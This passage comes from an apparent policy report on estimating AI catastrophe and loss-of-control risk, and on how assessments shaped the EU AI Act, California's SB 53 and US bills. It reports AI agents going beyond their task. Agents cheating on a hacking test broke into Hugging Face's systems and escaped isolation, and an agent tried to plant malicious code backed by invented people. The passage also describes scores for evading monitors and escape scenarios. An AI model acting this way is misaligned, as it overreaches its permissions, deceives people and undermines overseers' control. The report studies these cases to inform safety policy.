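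Suppose 100 reactor-years produce one near miss with a 1% chance of core damage and two with a 0.1% chance each. The probabilities add up to 1.2%, which implies a rate of about one core-damage accident per 8,000 reactor-years, even though no core was damaged. Regulators can also track this rate over time and see which safety systems keep failing.

Aviation shows why near misses need to be shared. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

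NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers since 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Because reporting is voluntary, NASA can't calculate accident rates from the reports, but it can use them to identify a confusing procedure before it causes a fatal accident.

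### The 2026 agent incidents as precursors

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines a near miss as an unwanted event that causes no loss but could have caused one under different conditions. The break-in at Hugging Face caused harm, so it was an incident. For loss of control, however, it was at most a near miss, because people stopped the agents.

The agents were taking a hacking test and tried to get the answers, which they correctly guessed were on Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 of them used an improvised message board and about 700 took part in the intrusion, according to Bouke. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. OpenAI has conceded that it missed early warning signs in the preceding weeks, and has since notified more than 100 organisations that may have been affected by its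 models.

AISI's incident happened later that July. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer refused the code. AISI says that this was not an escape, because it had deliberately allowed internet access, and that it has found no resulting harm. But it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

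AISI's report is especially useful for estimating risk because it gives the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The other five models had no such cases in a combined 44 runs, which is still consistent with a combined rate of up to 6.6%.

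These rates can't be applied directly to ordinary use because AISI had switched off some safeguards and, in some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The runs also weren't independent, since some agents reused accounts left by earlier ones.

Bouke audited 22 incidents reported between January 2025 and September 2026. He divides the chance of an unsanctioned effect into two parts:

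chance of an effect = chance that the agent tries × chance that the environment lets it through

He cites two experiments that measured both attempts and successes. In one, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41% of all runs, or half of those with an attempt. In the other, agents made an attempt in 23 of 25 runs but succeeded in only three. Agents made attempts at similar rates in both experiments, and the difference in outcomes came mostly from the barriers. Better training mainly reduces attempts, while better isolation mainly reduces the share that succeed.

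The environment did not block the action in 20 of the 22 incidents, and in 19 of them an environment that was supposed to be isolated had an open route to the internet. We can't conclude from this that barriers fail 90% of the time, because people mostly report attempts that succeed, and the reports omit how many attempts the barriers blocked. A precursor programme for AI would most need to collect that number.

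The incidents have already revealed one cause that is fairly easy to address, which is that agents get stuck on tasks that may be impossible. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's hacking test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Bouke calculated that agents were 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. Testers can check that each task is possible and give agents an accepted way to report that they are stuck, though this second measure only works if the software responds. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort an impossible task, but the command didn't work, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

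Analysts can't yet take the last step of the reactor method, which is to calculate how close each event came to disaster. Suppose there are 20 such incidents in a year. The yearly risk is about 2% if each has a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to permanent loss of control, but 0.002% if the chance is one in a million. Nobody has an equivalent of the plant model to help choose between these figures. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists as an open question which small deviations are warning signs of larger ones, and how far analysts can extrapolate from them.

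In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. A sceptic could reply that the agents were cheating on a test and showed no sign of seeking lasting independence. The incident reports are consistent with both views.

### A risk model for loss of control

A model of deliberate loss of control could follow the same order as the incidents:

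| Step | Possible evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tries something outside its task | Logs of tests and real use | Reliable rates outside testing |
| The environment lets it through | Counts of blocked and successful attempts | Blocked attempts in most reports |
| Nobody stops it in time | Tests of monitoring, detection times | Incidents that nobody noticed |
| People can't regain control | Shutdown drills, simulations | Any real case |
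| Serious harm follows | Invented scenarios | Any real case |

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in measuring the AI system's contribution. It uses 29 tests to score a model's misaligned motives, its harmful capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring, then multiplies the three scores. A model that scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.072, less than a model that scores 0.5 on all three (0.125), because a low score on any factor limits the product.

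They then tested 13 models on 400 simulated cases. A model failed a case if it completed a harmful objective without the monitor noticing. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. For individual combinations of model and scenario, the measured correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation.

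This is useful because fairly cheap tests predicted the results of longer simulations, while capability alone did not. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but GPT-5.2 failed less often. However, Huang and colleagues built the simulations from the same motives, capabilities and methods of evasion that their score measures, which made a high correlation more likely. The monitor, GPT-4.1, was also much older than most of the models it monitored. All the evidence comes from tests, which models may recognise as tests.

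Doubling the score doesn't mean that loss of control becomes twice as likely. To estimate that probability from the score, an analyst would need to know how many agents are running, how well companies isolate them and how quickly people respond. The Singapore Consensus recommends estimating the chance that each control strategy succeeds. Companies could start by rehearsing shutdowns and measuring how often their monitors catch planted misbehaviour.

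Some risks don't fit into the model. If people gradually hand over decisions until they can't take them back, there may be no break-in or blocked attempt to count. Jackson and colleagues note that loss of control has no historical analogues from which to map scenarios, and no shared catalogue of steps like the one security experts use for cyberattacks. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* said that AI systems were not yet capable of causing loss of control, and that there was too little evidence to tell when they would be. A model built from the table could show which safeguard is weakest. But any overall probability would still depend mainly on the last two rows, where forecasters have nothing firmer to use than the judgements behind the extinction estimates.

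### Heavy-tailed losses

Even a good record of incidents can give the wrong average if a few enormous losses dominate the total. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. A common model is the Pareto curve, in which *m* is the smallest loss and *α* determines how quickly larger losses become rarer:

*P*(loss > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^*α*

average loss = *αm*/(*α* − 1), if *α* is greater than 1

Suppose the smallest loss is $1 million and *α* is 1.1. The average loss is then $11 million, and half of that average comes from losses above $1 billion, which occur about once in 2,000 incidents. A record of 100 incidents has a 95% chance of containing no such losses. The average of a record without them would typically be half the true average or less.

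Collecting a few more incidents doesn't solve the problem. If *α* is 1.2, the average is $6 million, but if it is 1.05, the average is $21 million. If *α* is 1 or below, there is no finite average. With 100 incidents, an analyst could estimate *α* only to within about 0.2, so the data couldn't show whether the average is finite.

Carpenter and colleagues assume the average loss is finite. A cap on losses, such as the value of the world economy, guarantees that it is, but the result may then depend heavily on the cap. Nobody has enough data to know which distribution AI losses follow. If loss of control could destroy everything people value, its contribution to the average would depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure.

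Assessors can avoid part of the problem by reporting the chance that losses exceed each of several amounts, such as $1 million, $100 million and $10 billion. The estimates for small losses may be based on good data even when those for large losses are guesses, and readers can see which estimates are guesses.

### Bounds, ranges and scenarios

When analysts can't defend a single number, the best alternative depends on the evidence and the decision. A range makes sense if they have some evidence for every step, as they do for ransomware. A bound is better if the evidence is one-sided, such as a record with no incidents or a count that surely misses some. For loss of control, analysts lack evidence for the steps that matter most, so a set of scenarios reflects what they know more accurately than a range that would run from almost zero to almost one.

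Scenarios can still help officials decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose a precaution costs $20 million a year and would reliably prevent a loss of $100 billion. It is worth the money if the yearly chance of that loss is more than one in 5,000. People who put the chance at 1% or 0.1% can both support the precaution, while someone who puts it at one in a million would oppose it. As with the hospital rule, officials only need to know whether the chance is above or below the break-even point, though they also have to judge whether the precaution would work.

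This method can be abused, because a large enough imagined loss will justify any precaution. Carpenter and colleagues warn that being able to imagine the end of the world doesn't justify the strictest possible rule. A scenario should therefore include what people would do to stop the catastrophe and what early evidence would make it seem more or less likely. For loss of control, such evidence might include agents resisting shutdown in ordinary use or a rise in blocked attempts per thousand runs, both of which companies could start counting now.

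## Have risk assessments shaped AI laws and public opinion so far?

Official assessments of AI risk have influenced several laws, mainly through their arguments and recommendations. Hardly any of these assessments estimate how likely a disaster is, so we have little evidence about how a quantified baseline would affect a bill.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission started preparing the AI Act in 2018, took advice from a group of 52 experts, and published an impact assessment with the proposed law in April 2021. The summary, *Impact assessment on a Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, warns that some AI systems may threaten people's safety and fundamental rights, and may make existing dangers more likely or more intense. The Commission expected compliance to cost a supplier about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, but the summary doesn't estimate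 how large the risks are or how much harm the rules would prevent.

The Act kept the approach the assessment recommended, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and few for most others. But the same institution wrote both the assessment and the proposal and published them together, so it is hard to tell whether the analysis led to the choice or justified it afterwards.

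The assessment can't have informed the Act's rules on frontier models, because the 2021 proposal didn't contain any. The European Parliament and the Council added them later, in negotiations that ended in December 2023. Under these rules, officials presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. But the amount of computation used in training is only a rough indicator of hazard. A developer with a more efficient training method could build a stronger model than last year's and stay below the threshold.

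Recital 111 of the Act calls the threshold "initial" and says officials should adjust it as technology changes and supplement it with benchmarks that strongly predict systemic risk. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published several studies on how to do that in October 2025, more than a year after the Act came into force. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that "systemic risk" in the Act is less a concrete threshold than a stand-in for what regulators don't know about these models.

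That description seems fair, but a lack of evidence can be a good reason to require tests. Companies whose models exceed the threshold must evaluate them and assess their systemic risks, so the EU should eventually get some of the evidence it lacked when it chose the threshold.

### Britain and the international reports

The British government published *Frontier AI: Capabilities and Risks* in October 2023, a week before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. An accompanying paper by the Government Office for Science set out five scenarios for 2030. It found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from AI and noted that many experts considered this very unlikely, but it did not estimate the probability.

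Ministers had announced the summit in June and had already set up the taskforce that became AISI, so the paper can't have prompted either decision. At most, it helped 28 countries agree at Bletchley that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In July 2024, a new British government promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but it hadn't introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

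The summit did lead to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first full edition came out in January 2025. An advisory panel with representatives from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD supports its authors. AI was changing too quickly for an annual report, so they had to publish an interim update by October 2025. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview published with the second edition, the report's chair said that it was now up to policymakers to act, and that he didn't expect that month's summit in India to produce a treaty.

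Neither edition recommends policies, so their influence is hard to measure, but one of their ideas has spread. The first edition called the choice between acting early and waiting for evidence an "evidence dilemma". California's expert advisers quoted this passage in June 2025, and a UN panel used the same phrase in July 2026.

These groups did not reach the idea independently. Bengio chairs the international report, reviewed a draft of the Californian one and co-chairs the UN panel. A legislator who hears the same thing from all three may be hearing largely one group's view.

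### California

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not people used them for anything risky, and he said a law should rest on an empirical analysis of where AI's capabilities were heading. This is a rare case of a politician citing a lack of analysis as a reason to reject an AI law. Lobbying against the bill by much of the industry and several Californian members of Congress may also have influenced him.

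Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to lead a study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in draft in March 2025 and in final form that June. It presents evidence of hazards that has emerged since the veto, including o3's virology results and Anthropic's tighter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. On the probability of the worst harms, Bommasani and colleagues report only that experts disagree. Some expect these harms within months, while others don't expect them for decades.

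Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in early 2025. At first it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, three weeks after the final report, he added duties to publish safety information and report incidents, and he credited the report for them. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. It follows the report's recommendations closely, except on outside evaluation:

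| Recommendation | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Companies disclose their safety practices and testing | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Developers may not punish safety staff who report catastrophic dangers |
| Outside evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators | Large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but don't have to use any; evaluators get no new protection |
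| Reporting of harmful incidents | Developers report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days |
| Thresholds that officials can revise | A state department recommends updates to the definitions every year |

The timing and Wiener's own account make this the best-documented case of an assessment influencing an AI law. The law's opening findings also mention the expert group. But SB 1047 had already included safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, so those ideas didn't originate with the report. The report more likely helped settle which parts of the failed bill Newsom would accept. The new law kept the disclosure duties but dropped the shutdown requirement and the special liability for catastrophes. Nobody knows whether a similar law would have passed without the report.

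*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, also traces SB 53's approach to the Californian report, and says the law inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. Singer was a lead writer of the report, so he is not a neutral judge of its influence. New York's legislature had passed its bill in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, although the governor later negotiated wording closer to California's.

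SB 53 should also produce some of the estimates the report lacked, because large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The gap in outside evaluation has also narrowed, since California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products in September 2026, according to *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

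### The UN panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel published its first output, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN dialogue on governing AI.

The panel cites a survey of economists, AI researchers and superforecasters whose median forecast for American productivity growth by 2030 was about 1.2% a year, or about 2% if AI advances rapidly. But it gives no number for the chance that people will use AI to start a pandemic, saying only that the extent of the risk remains "poorly understood". The medians from Williams and colleagues' survey of experts were already available, though the panel may have thought them too weak to repeat. Readers who see a number only for growth may conclude that the pandemic risk can't be estimated.

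At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). This was his own advice, as the panel's mandate doesn't allow it to prescribe policy. The panel also found that governments and companies have created more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI but rarely measure whether they work.

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. The panel describes the incident as a combination of a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't find the uncertainty reassuring either. It is too early to look for the panel's influence on any law. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a second dialogue in May 2027.

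### Bills in Congress

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would come close to requiring a baseline risk assessment. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers of the largest models submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would collect data on the likelihood of loss of control, use by hostile groups and other dangers. Within 360 days it would have to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on what it learned. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

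The bill would make testing compulsory, with a heavy penalty, to gather evidence before most of the regulation is decided. Congress has not passed it.

Members of Congress proposed many more AI bills in 2026. None of those in this table had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Published risk plans, incident reports and outside review | In a House committee |
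| AI Kill Switch Act | A working method of shutting down advanced systems | Introduced in the House |
| Secure AI Development Act | A framework for testing frontier models before release | Introduced in the Senate |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Proposed by a senator |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligent AI | Introduced |

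The FRONTIER Act has been revised the most. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July with four colleagues. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would let the commerce secretary restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) cites Trahan's office as saying the bill would also replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with a federal one. By December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, the revised version left stronger state laws in place and set no binding federal safety standards.

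Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. The Secure AI Development Act came out that same day and the AI Kill Switch Act two days later, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The news may have hurried both bills along, but staff probably started drafting them earlier. The FRONTIER Act's main ideas can't have come from the break-in, because Obernolte and Trahan had published them in a draft on 4 June. The sponsors of the later Stop Rogue AI Act did cite the incident as a reason for their bill.

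In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026), a former technology adviser at the Commerce Department, proposes a bipartisan commission of lawmakers, former officials, companies and independent experts, which would first report after six months. She compares it with the commission that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Her four questions for it cover the government's role, AI companies' duties, information sharing and alliances, but not the size of the risks. Baird thinks the industry's own warnings should have ended the debate over whether to act, so she no longer sees the size of the risks as the issue. The commission could still estimate it, and would need to if it wanted to show which proposed remedies were worth their cost.

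Congress hasn't created the commission. Democrats won both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. President Trump could also veto a bill. He prefers "self-policing", and in September he and the heads of the main AI companies signed a largely voluntary accord (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

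### The warnings of September 2026

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving the AI industry and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead irresponsibly. His posts spread quickly. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, wrote that Coxon was right and gave his own estimate of the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade as more than 10%.

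Lawmakers responded within days. The Straits Times reports that their reaction was broader than it had been after earlier warnings from AI company staff, with responses from people who seldom join debates about AI. Republican Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of the House. Democratic senators with presidential hopes called for new rules.

There is only weak evidence that Hubinger's frightening figure had more effect in a week than years of careful reports. Reuters attributes the reaction to Coxon's accusations, and none of the lawmakers it quotes mentioned the figure. Hawley and Blumenthal each wrote to OpenAI that week, but they asked about its agents' break-ins and evasion of safeguards.

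Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a more prominent person, had given a larger number a year earlier. According to Associated Press, he said in 2025 that there was a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". His phrase covers more than extinction, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, if a number alone could influence Congress, his should have had more effect at the time. The July break-ins and the start of an election campaign came between the two statements.

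Nobody can isolate the effect of one post, because other events happened in the same fortnight. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Amodei published an essay urging a slower pace on 12 September, and Trump dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a "hoax" on 14 September.

The lawmakers quoted by Reuters didn't mention any formal estimate either. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. That is less than a third of Hubinger's figure, even though it covers a period several times as long. A legislator looking for an estimate in September 2026 was much more likely to come across Hubinger's than the tournament's.

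The warnings produced statements and letters within a week, but three months later Congress had passed no law in response. The Californian report attracted much less attention, yet parts of it were law after 104 days. Perhaps warnings are better at getting lawmakers to take up a subject, while assessments are better at supplying the text of the law. Rules on pathogen research seem to have developed similarly, with accidents drawing attention and estimates informing the text. But these are only a few cases, and they differ in many other ways. California, for example, had a governor who had asked for advice and a senator with a bill ready to amend.

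The November election doesn't show how much the warnings changed public opinion. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The poll didn't ask about AI and data centres separately, and voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, so some of the 56% were surely thinking about their electricity bills.

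### Do risk estimates change the public's mind?

People who think AI is dangerous tend to want more regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) examined this link using a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, which measured support for slowing AI development and banning some kinds of it. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Elsey and colleagues, 2024) found that American voters rated 18 AI risks as more likely and more harmful than AI experts did, and also wanted slower development.

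Such surveys can't show that raising someone's estimate of the risk would make them support a law. Distrust of technology companies could cause both a high estimate of the risk and support for a law. Some people may also decide they want regulation and then judge the risk to match.

Surveying the same people before and after they hear an argument gives better evidence of whether it changed their views. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Respondents estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI development went "largely unimpeded", which is close to a baseline with no new rules.

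The mean answer rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which makes the change look more like 20 points. People who knew little about the subject moved most, by 12 points on average. Of the ten self-described experts, two moved down and none moved up.

This audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction and was already very worried. When AI researchers were asked a similar question in 2023, without the assumption of unimpeded development, their median answer was 5%. There was also no comparison group, so some of the change could come from a wish to please the speaker, who co-wrote the study. And the audience heard an hour of argument and discussion, so the result doesn't show how a number alone would affect people's views. Experts' views may be harder to change in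 general. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts were given short readings on safety, and their concern then rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance.

Randomised experiments on other subjects suggest that people can accept a number without changing their views on policy. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Većkalov and colleagues told some of their 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message clearly corrected people's beliefs about how many scientists agree, but it made them only slightly more worried and didn't directly increase their support for public action.

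Stories may have a larger effect. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested an AI system that helps people write a story about their own life under a future policy or disaster. In two experiments, one on science funding and one on attacks on satellites, researchers randomly assigned about 1,900 people to write such a story, read a text by an expert, or write about something unrelated. The table shows the effect of the stories in standard deviations. An effect of 0.5 would put the average story writer above about 69% of the comparison group.

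| Outcome | Compared with the expert text | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels: science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| How close the risk feels: satellites | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes: science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Policy attitudes: satellites | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Subtracting one column from the other gives a rough estimate of the expert text's own effect. The text made the two risks feel closer by about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. But it changed policy attitudes by only about 0.13 for satellites and by nothing, or slightly in the wrong direction, for science funding, so making a risk feel close is evidently not enough to change what people want done about it.

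Personalised stories can make an unlikely disaster seem as probable as a likely one. Baseline assessments exist partly to correct that mistake, so governments still have reason not to replace them with stories.

Assessors sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). Giving a numerical range, such as an unemployment figure with its upper and lower limits, reduced trust only slightly, while vague verbal warnings about uncertainty reduced it more. The ranges they tested were narrow, so one as wide as the range for SaferAI's ransomware scenario might reduce trust more.

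### Do officials use the evidence?

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that researchers have studied politicians much less than the public. It reports surveys of local officials in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT became popular. Support for government oversight of AI among Republican officials rose to a majority between the two surveys. Trying the technology or reading about it may have persuaded them, but so much else changed that year that the surveys can't identify a cause.

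In an experiment reported in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy and randomly varied the message. Stories engaged the legislators about as well as expert information did, even on such a technical subject. The experiment measured responses to the emails, such as clicks on links, so it doesn't show whether the messages affected how legislators voted.

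The best evidence that research can change what governments do comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) randomly invited some mayors to a session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Learning about the research made a mayor's town 10 percentage points more likely to be sending such letters more than a year later. The letters are cheap, they raise money and hardly anyone objects to them, but limits on frontier AI have none of these advantages.

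Evidence is less likely to persuade officials who already hold strong views. Baekgaard and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret figures comparing public and private services. Many misread the figures when the correct answer contradicted their opinion of privatisation, and giving them more evidence increased the influence of their prior opinions. AI regulation has not yet divided American politicians neatly by party, so they might judge a baseline assessment more fairly now than after such a split.

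Officials may also remember an estimate, such as Righetti's 1%, and forget the wide range around it. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How do policymakers update their beliefs?*, found that officials working on international development paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was. They also gave more weight to good news than to bad.

Governments don't always use strong evidence, even when they paid for the research. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed 73 trials that American cities had run on their own letters and messages. The cities later adopted only 27% of the versions tested, and the strength of the results did little to predict which. The best predictor was whether the city already sent that kind of message. Cities adopted the tested version 67% of the time when they did, and 12% of the time when the message was new. This is a correlation,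 since cities weren't randomly assigned to have existing letters. But it suggests that an AI risk estimate is more likely to be used if it can inform a decision officials already make regularly, such as in California's yearly review of the definitions in SB 53.

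## Who should make the estimate, and how does it become a legal limit?

To turn a risk estimate into a legal limit, lawmakers have to choose what to measure, how much of it to allow and what happens when a developer exceeds that level. Current AI laws leave most of these choices to developers.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Lawmakers can base a threshold on the computation used to train a model, on the model's capabilities or on the risk it creates. California's compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's.

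Compute is the easiest of the three to apply. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to consider, among other things, two questions when it recommends changes to the law's definitions: whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on both, while nobody can measure a model's risk before the model exists. But compute is a poor guide to harm, so it is better for deciding which companies have duties than for deciding what is safe.

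A risk threshold is closest to what the public cares about, but it is the hardest to measure. Regulators can partly avoid this problem by using the risk threshold to set a capability threshold. In the invented hospital example, criminals make 300 attempts a year with AI, and each successful attempt causes $1.5 million in losses. If parliament limits the expected loss to $45 million a year, the success rate can't exceed 10%. Analysts then estimate the test score at which a model would raise attackers' success rate to 10%, and the regulator requires safeguards at a somewhat lower score to leave a margin.

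If attempts later rise to 400 a year, the highest tolerable success rate falls to 7.5%, and the regulator has to lower the capability threshold even though no model has changed. A capability threshold that isn't based on a risk threshold doesn't show the regulator when to revise it.

### Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit

American and European guidance for large aircraft asks manufacturers to show that any catastrophic system failure, such as one that destroys the aircraft, would happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this limit from the accident record. Airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them.

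AI regulators would struggle at every step because they have no long accident record, no agreed list of failures and no obvious equivalent of a flight hour. Dividing the allowed risk among models is also harder. Suppose a government accepted a yearly chance of one in 1,000 that AI would help someone start an epidemic. With 20 frontier models in use, an equal share would be one in 20,000 each, and it would shrink with every new release. The models' risks might not simply add up, because the same attacker could use any of 20 similar models.

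Besides the numerical limit, European aviation rules require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The numerical limit protects passengers only if someone classifies the failure correctly. Boeing classed a malfunction of MCAS, the flight-control software on its 737 MAX, as less than catastrophic because it expected pilots to correct the problem within seconds. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore didn't apply. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own staff.

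Countries also choose different limits for the same technology. Behrens and Özcan report that France's limit on reactor core damage is ten times stricter than the American one. Britain relies less on numerical limits and makes operators reduce risks until reducing them further would be disproportionately expensive.

### Average losses and very large ones

One system can have a lower average loss than another but a higher chance of a very large loss, so limits on these two measures can rank the systems in opposite orders. Both systems in this table are invented.

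| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | $40 million every year | A one-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $20 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $40 million | $20 million |
| Yearly chance of losing over $1 billion | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |
| Limit of $30 million on the expected loss | Fails | Passes |
| Limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of losing over $1 billion | Passes | Fails |

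Both limits are defensible. A legislator who wants to minimise total losses over many decades should prefer B, while one who worries about a loss the country couldn't recover from should prefer A. Avoiding such a loss seems more important for the worst AI risks, but a single cut-off is crude, because a limit on the chance of losing over $1 billion treats a $1.1 billion loss the same as a $1 trillion loss.

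Dutch guidance for hazardous industrial sites dealt with this with a sliding scale. It allowed accidents that kill ten or more people no more than once in 100,000 years, and those that kill 100 or more no more than once in 10 million years. An accident with ten times the deaths had to be 100 times rarer, so the guidance treated one accident that kills 100 people as worse than ten accidents that kill ten each.

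Lawmakers must also decide which part of an uncertain estimate has to stay below the limit. For AI that passes both of Righetti's tests, his central estimate of the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic is about 1%, but his range reaches 13%. A 2% limit would allow that AI if it applied to the central estimate, but not if it applied to the top of the range. Applying the limit to the top of the range gives developers a reason to pay for better evidence, because narrowing the range could get their model approved. If the limit applies to the central estimate instead, the public bears the risk that the true figure is higher.

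### What SB 53 and the EU Code require

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
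- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The epidemics in Righetti's model would generally meet the definition, but the attacks in SaferAI's ransomware scenario would not, because each costs less than $1 million and human criminals direct them. Even a thousand such attacks would not meet it, whatever their total cost.

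The definition sets a level of severity but no probability, and a court could read "material" in many ways. An earlier draft covered only incidents with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, that version did not prescribe particular standards for companies' safety plans, and the final law doesn't either. Large developers have to explain how they define and assess their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

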